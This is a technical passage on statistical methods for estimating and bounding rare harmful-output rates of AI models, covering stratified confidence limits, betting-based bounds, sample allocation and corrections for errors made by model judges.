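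*Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean* (Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, 2024) shows the same problem in a t-test for stratified samples. The paper develops methods for auditing elections, where almost every ballot matches its machine reading. In its example, 99% of the values in each of two equal strata are 0.505 and the rest are 0, so the true mean is one half. If an auditor draws 50 values from each stratum, there is a 37% chance that none of them is 0. The sample then has no variation, and the auditor would wrongly conclude from the test that the mean is above one half.

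### Sharper limits

Three separate 95% limits all hold at once only about 86% of the time, so their sum is not guaranteed to be a 95% limit on the total. The standard correction raises each limit to 98.3% confidence, which brings the sum to 0.0011. This is valid but conservative, because it allows for every stratum having its worst plausible rate at the same time.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derive a better confidence limit for tests that produce no failures. Their intended application is nuclear protection systems, where the strata are types of incident.

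1. If the stratum rates are $p_h$, the chance of seeing no failures is about $e^{-\sum_h n_h p_h}$.
2. A set of rates is plausible if this chance is at least 5%, which means that $\sum_h n_h p_h$ is at most 3.
3. Under that constraint, the target rate $\sum_h W_h p_h$ is highest when all the failures come from the stratum with the largest $W_h/n_h$. The upper limit is therefore

$$3\,\max_h \frac{W_h}{n_h}.$$

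If 10,000 draws in the Neyman proportions produced no failures, this limit would be 0.00052, compared with 0.00089 from adding the corrected limits.

When some tests fail, an evaluator can still find an upper limit by searching over all combinations of stratum rates. Spertus and colleagues credit Wendell and Schmee with an exact method of this kind from 1996. For each candidate target rate, the method finds the highest probability that any combination of stratum rates gives to an estimate as low as the one observed. The upper limit is the highest candidate for which this probability is at least 5%.

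For the typical Neyman result this gives about 0.00084, which is still high because the method compares results only by their estimates. It does not rule out nearly all failures coming from the bottom stratum and almost none from the top, although that distribution could not plausibly produce 51 failures in the top stratum. The search also becomes too large when there are many strata.

Health statisticians have the same problem with age-adjusted death rates, which are weighted sums of small counts. *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals* (Talih, Anderson and Parker, 2022) compares four approximate solutions. The oldest, by Fay and Feuer, adds one imaginary death to the age group where one death adds most to the rate, then takes the limit from a gamma distribution with the matching mean and variance. In the example, the extra failure goes in the bottom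 stratum, and the limit is 0.00071. With no failures, the method gives the same limit as Bishop and Povyakalo's formula. Nobody has proved that the Fay–Feuer limit always reaches its stated confidence level, but it did in all of the simulations, while the three newer methods sometimes fell below theirs on sparse data.

### Limits from betting

A betting argument gives limits with a proof and also lets the evaluator stop testing at any time. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* sets out the general method, and Spertus and colleagues extend it to strata. It works as follows:

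1. Choose a candidate target rate and a set of stratum rates that would produce it.
2. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets before each test that the output will be safe, at odds that would be fair if the chosen rates were correct.
3. If the true rates are at least as high as the chosen ones, the gambler cannot expect to make money. The chance that the dollar ever grows to 20 is then at most 1 in 20.
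4. Reject the candidate if the gambler reaches 20 dollars against every set of stratum rates that would produce it. The upper limit is the highest candidate that survives.

Let η be the chosen failure rate. A gambler who starts with one dollar and stakes everything on each test multiplies the money by 1/(1 − η) after every safe output. After n safe outputs the gambler has about $e^{n\eta}$ dollars, which reaches 20 when nη is 3, so the rule of three is a special case. A single failure would lose everything, so in practice the gambler must stake less.

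This method works better than adding limits because the winnings from different strata multiply. With three strata, the corrected sum requires evidence worth 59 dollars in each stratum. The betting method only requires the three winnings to multiply to 20, for example with about 2.7 dollars in each stratum.

If the evaluator in the example based the stakes on the true stratum rates, the typical limit would be about 0.00075. For a random sample with two failures, the same method gives 0.00077, while the exact limit is 0.00063. The method's limit is higher because it allows the evaluator to stop sampling at any time.

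### Allocating draws to lower the limit

When an evaluator expects no failures in any stratum, proportional allocation gives the lowest limit. The largest value of $W_h/n_h$ is at least 1/n, and it equals 1/n only when the number of draws in each stratum is proportional to its weight. The limit is then 3/n, the same as for a random sample without failures.

If the top stratum is likely to produce failures, a compromise works better. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) starts from an allocation that minimises variance and caps the importance weights. With a cap of C, each stratum gets at least 1/C of its proportional share, and the remaining draws follow the usual variance rule. In the example, a cap of 1.125 gives the three strata about 8,000, 950 and 1,050 draws. The table compares the Fay–Feuer confidence limits for typical results.

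| Allocation of 10,000 draws | Bottom 90% | Next 9% | Top 1% | Relative error | Typical upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,000 | 900 | 100 | 66% | 0.00063 |
| Capped weights | 8,000 | 950 | 1,050 | 30% | 0.00053 |
| Neyman | 5,157 | 2,306 | 2,537 | 24% | 0.00071 |
| Equal | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 26% | 0.00099 |
| Almost all at high scores | 100 | 1,000 | 8,900 | 127% | 0.027 |

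The capped allocation has a lower limit than either proportional or Neyman allocation, and its relative error is only slightly higher than the minimum.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) found a related effect when choosing which benchmark questions to ask a model. If some questions are very unlikely to be selected, their importance weights are large, and the gambler must make small bets to avoid going broke, so the limits narrow slowly. Choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than concentrating on the most informative ones.

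Hait also derives an allocation for evaluators who need a separate confidence interval for every stratum. If each interval's width is proportional to $\sigma_h/\sqrt{n_h}$, the total width is smallest when $n_h$ is proportional to $(W_h\sigma_h)^{2/3}$. In the example, this would lower the bottom stratum's share of the draws from 52% to 45%, when it should rise. The rule does not suit a stratum with no observed failures, because the upper limit there falls as $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt{n}$. Hait advises treating such strata separately.

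No allocation of tests can remove the uncertainty from the bottom stratum. Even if all 10,000 tests went there and none failed, the stratum could still contribute up to 0.00027 to the overall failure rate, more than the true p. Lowering this limit to a tenth of p would take about 119,000 tests without a failure. At the stratum's true failure rate, the chance of that many tests all passing is only about 30%.

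An evaluator can reduce the upper confidence limit by assuming that lower scores mean lower failure rates. When neither of the lower two strata has an observed failure, they can together contribute up to 0.00052 to the limit under Neyman allocation. This falls to 0.00040 if the bottom stratum's rate is at most equal to the middle one's, and to 0.00019 if it is at most a tenth of the middle one's. The tests provide little evidence for either assumption, so an evaluator who uses one should state it next to the limit.

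Uncertain stratum weights can also raise the limit. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 failure-free tests over five types of incident, with only six tests on the rarest type. The limit is 0.001 if the weights are right. If the rarest type became ten percentage points more common, the limit would rise to 0.040. Running 300 more tests on that type would keep the limit to 0.0022, and running 300 more on every type would keep it at 0.001. Oversampling high scores similarly gives some protection against an increase in high-scoring traffic.

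### Failures that the sampler never reaches

As in the earlier example with two types of failure, importance sampling can miss some failures and still have a small estimated error, so an upper limit based on that error can be too low. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives an example that amounts to the following. A standard normal variable counts as a failure if it is above 4 or below −4.04, and the sampler draws from a normal distribution centred on 4. In 1,000 draws, it will almost certainly produce no values below −4.04, so the estimate will miss 46% of the failure probability.

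The reported relative error would be only about 7%, because the draws above 4 agree well with one another. A 95% upper limit based on the normal approximation would be about 0.000035, below the true probability of 0.000058. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) explains that the results look just as they would if the missed region did not exist.

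*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) calculates a high-confidence limit on a failure probability using the safeguard mentioned earlier, which takes some draws from the original distribution. This limit can be valid but still high. If 1,000 of 10,000 prompts come from deployment and none fails in a new way, failures that the rest of the sampler cannot reach could still occur at a rate of 0.003, about 13 times the p in the example.

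### What a false positive costs

The target rate has so far meant the rate at which the chosen judge would call outputs harmful. Suppose instead that the rates in the example are those that careful human reviewers would find, and that a model does the judging. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs it flags, and let f be its false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs it flags. The flagged rate in stratum h is then

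$$q_h = s\,p_h + f\,(1-p_h).$$

If f is 1 in 10,000 in the bottom stratum, false positives there add 0.00009 to the estimate, about 40% of p. Dobi and colleagues, whose system measures rule-breaking content on Pinterest, show that the relative bias is $f/p - (1-s+f)$. The false-positive rate therefore matters much more than the sensitivity when the harm is rare, because the relative effect of a fixed false-positive rate grows as the harm gets rarer, while missing a tenth of harmful outputs always lowers the estimate by a tenth.

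False positives also undo much of the gain from oversampling. The bottom stratum gets few draws for its size, so each false positive there adds 0.000175 to the estimate. With 5,157 draws in that stratum, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Even if the evaluator knew the false-positive rate f exactly and subtracted the bias, the relative error under Neyman allocation would rise from 24% to about 60%.

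Some model judges make far more errors than this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviews made the same criticism, and estimated its sensitivity at 87.1% and its false-positive rate at 3.2%. A harm judge with that false-positive rate would flag about 140 harmless outputs for every harmful one in the example. Judges may make fewer errors on clear-cut harms, but an error rate that is acceptable in an ordinary benchmark can make an estimate of a rare harm's rate meaningless.

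### The standard correction and its error

The usual correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, solves the equation above for the true rate. In each stratum,

$$\hat p_h = \frac{\hat q_h - \hat f}{\hat s - \hat f}.$$

The evaluator estimates s and f from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both humans and the judge have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the following approximate variance, here written for a single stratum:

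$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_h) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q_h(1-q_h)}{n_h} + \frac{(1-p_h)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{p_h^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1}\right],$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs in the calibration set. The first term in the brackets is the sampling error in the flagged rate, and the other two come from estimating f and s. More judged outputs reduce only the first term.

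When harm is rare, the middle term is the main source of error. Suppose humans check 1,000 harmless outputs from the bottom stratum, where the true false-positive rate f is 1 in 10,000. There is a 90% chance that they find no false positives, in which case the correction removes none of the bias. If they find one, the estimated f is 0.001, and the correction subtracts about 0.0009 from a total that should be 0.000227. Estimating f well enough to keep this source of error to 10% of p would take about 157,000 checks.

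Humans could measure the bottom stratum's failure rate more precisely by judging the outputs themselves. With the same number of labels, the error in estimating a rate is proportional to the square root of that rate. Since f is ten times the stratum's true failure rate, the error in estimating f is about three times as large. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that, for a rare harm and a judge with high sensitivity, a corrected judge is more precise than human labels alone only if f is smaller than the failure rate.

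Their method for small calibration sets does not help here. To avoid an estimated error rate of zero, it adds two imaginary checks, one of them an error. After 1,000 checks with no false positives, the adjusted f is about 0.001, more than four times p. This adjustment is reasonable for a benchmark with 70% accuracy but too large for rates this low.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) shows how such corrections can fail. The study corrected the measured rates at which models recommended items missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimated specificity (1 − f) depended on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

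### Checking the flags

A solution that takes less work is to have humans review every flagged output. In the example, 10,000 tests produce only about 50 flags, nearly all of them in the top stratum. Rejecting the false ones removes the false-positive bias, with no need to estimate f. The estimated rate is then too low only by the share of harmful outputs that the judge misses.

An upper limit on p does not need an estimate of f either. False positives can only raise the flagged rate, so that rate is at least s times p. Dividing an upper limit on the flagged rate by a lower limit on s therefore gives an upper limit on p. If 10,000 random outputs produced no flags and the judge were known to catch at least half of harmful outputs, the 0.0003 limit on the flagged rate would give a limit of 0.0006 on p. The confidence levels of the two limits must be high enough that both hold together with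 the intended confidence.

The judge's sensitivity has to be estimated from human labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge for customer-service agents that make transactions, and found that it recognised only about 18% to 22% of failure patterns. On one dataset the judge flagged nothing, and the paper points out that reweighting its output therefore could not recover the true rate.

The judge's sensitivity is hardest to check in the bottom stratum, where it matters most. If the judge misses a tenth of harmful outputs, humans who read 1,000 unflagged outputs from the top stratum would expect to find about two misses, but in the bottom stratum they would have to read about a million to find one. An evaluator will usually have to assume that the judge is as sensitive in the bottom stratum as in the top. This may be wrong if the score and the judge both miss the same kinds of harm,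 because outputs with those harms would get a low score and no flag.

### Other corrections

Prediction-powered estimation starts from human labels and uses the judge to make the estimate more precise. The evaluator takes the average human label in the calibration set, then adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's average on a large sample and its average on the calibration set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that this method is more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge is poor.

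The gain depends on how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with the human ones. Suppose s is 90% and f is 1 in 10,000 in every stratum. With unlimited judge verdicts and the best multiple, this method would cut the variance of the human labels by about 89% in the top stratum but only 7% in the bottom one, where most flags are false.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the failure rate by constrained maximum likelihood, using a few outputs labeled by humans and many labeled only by a judge. For a harm this rare, a few human labels provide almost no information about f, so the estimate would depend heavily on the constraints.

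An evaluator who only needs to test whether a system meets a required limit can adjust the limit instead of the estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit α on the true failure rate into a limit of f + (s − f)α on the flagged rate. With s at 90% and f at 1 in 10,000, a limit of 0.0005 becomes 0.00055. Any error in f carries over directly into the new limit.

### Reusing a judge's error rates

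Calibration takes a lot of work, so evaluators may want to reuse s and f from another test. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the judge's errors depend only on whether the output is actually harmful. That is doubtful for score strata, because Dobi and colleagues found that false positives were usually borderline content and rarely benign, and borderline content is probably more common at high scores. If f were 1 in 1,000 in the top stratum and 1 in 10,000 in the bottom one, using the higher value everywhere would give a negative estimate.

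Fiedler studied the same shortcut for comparisons between models. If f and s are the same for both models, subtracting one flagged rate from the other cancels f, and the true difference is the flagged difference divided by s − f. If f or s differs between the models, dividing by s − f magnifies the resulting error, especially when the judge is poor.

In one test, Fiedler had a model judge biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. s − f was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. For biology, a comparison that assumed the judge had the same error rates on both models' answers favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

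For a rare harm, checking s − f for each model, as Fiedler recommends, is not enough to justify trusting a corrected comparison. A judge with s − f close to 0.9 for both versions of an assistant could have an f of 1 in 10,000 for one version and 2 in 10,000 for the other, perhaps because the new version discusses sensitive topics more openly. In the bottom stratum alone, this difference would create a false increase of 0.00009, almost as large as the change from halving the true rate.
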